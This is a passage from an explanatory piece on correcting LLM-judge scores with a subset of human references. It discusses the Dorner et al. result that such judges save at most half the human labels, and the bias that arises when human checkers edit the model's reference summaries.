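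A weighted version avoids this by taking λ times the corrected score plus (1 − λ) times the plain average on the human subset. With the best λ, it is never less precise than the human references alone. In the example, σ_d = 8 implies a correlation of 0.68 between the two kinds of score, and the weighted version has a standard error of about 0.75. Matching that precision without the model would take about 180 human references instead of 100.

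### When a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues show that the possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the true scores and the model-based ones. Even with unlimited model-based scores, the weighted correction makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They then prove that this factor can't exceed two, so the method saves at most half the human labels, under these conditions:

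- each output has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge also gives 0 or 1;
- the human labels cover a random sample, and the correction is unbiased;
- the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate gets a true score of 1.

The last condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the candidate is at the task. Even if such a judge often agrees with the truth, it may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time. If the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects one in nine right answers, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge accepts everything, it also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its scores contain no information and don't reduce the number of labels needed.

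The limit can be higher when judging is easier than the task or the judge is stronger than the candidate. For example, if the judge makes half as many errors as the candidate, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues tested several models on MMLU and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case.

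The proofs require true scores of 0 or 1, so the factor of two is not a strict limit for a summary score such as 74. For such scores, the weighted correction could save more than half the human references if the correlation were above about 0.71 (ρ² > 0.5). An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the first few dozen articles with both kinds of reference and then decide how many more human references to pay for.

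### Checkers who see the model's text first

The correction treats the human references as the truth. This is reasonable if people write them from the article alone, but they may be tempted to edit the model's reference instead because that is faster. Editors will probably fix a wrong name or score. They are less likely to change which facts the summary includes, their order or the phrasing, and they may miss a fluent mistake that they would never have written themselves.

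The edited references would then remain close to the model's, and so would the scores computed from them. Suppose the true difference is −3, but the difference measured with edited references is only −1. The corrected score would be 73 instead of 71. The differences would probably vary less between articles, so the standard error would shrink and the wrong score would look more precise. Candidates that write like the reference model would keep most of their advantage.

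Adding more edited references wouldn't help, because the same kind of bias remains in each one. Dorner and colleagues make the related point that labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers need correcting, just as a model's labels do.

A better procedure is to have people write their references before they see the model's. If that costs too much for the whole subset, one person could write references for a few dozen articles from the articles alone, while another edits the model's references for the same articles. Comparing the candidates' scores against the two sets would give a rough estimate of how much starting from the model's reference changes the scores.
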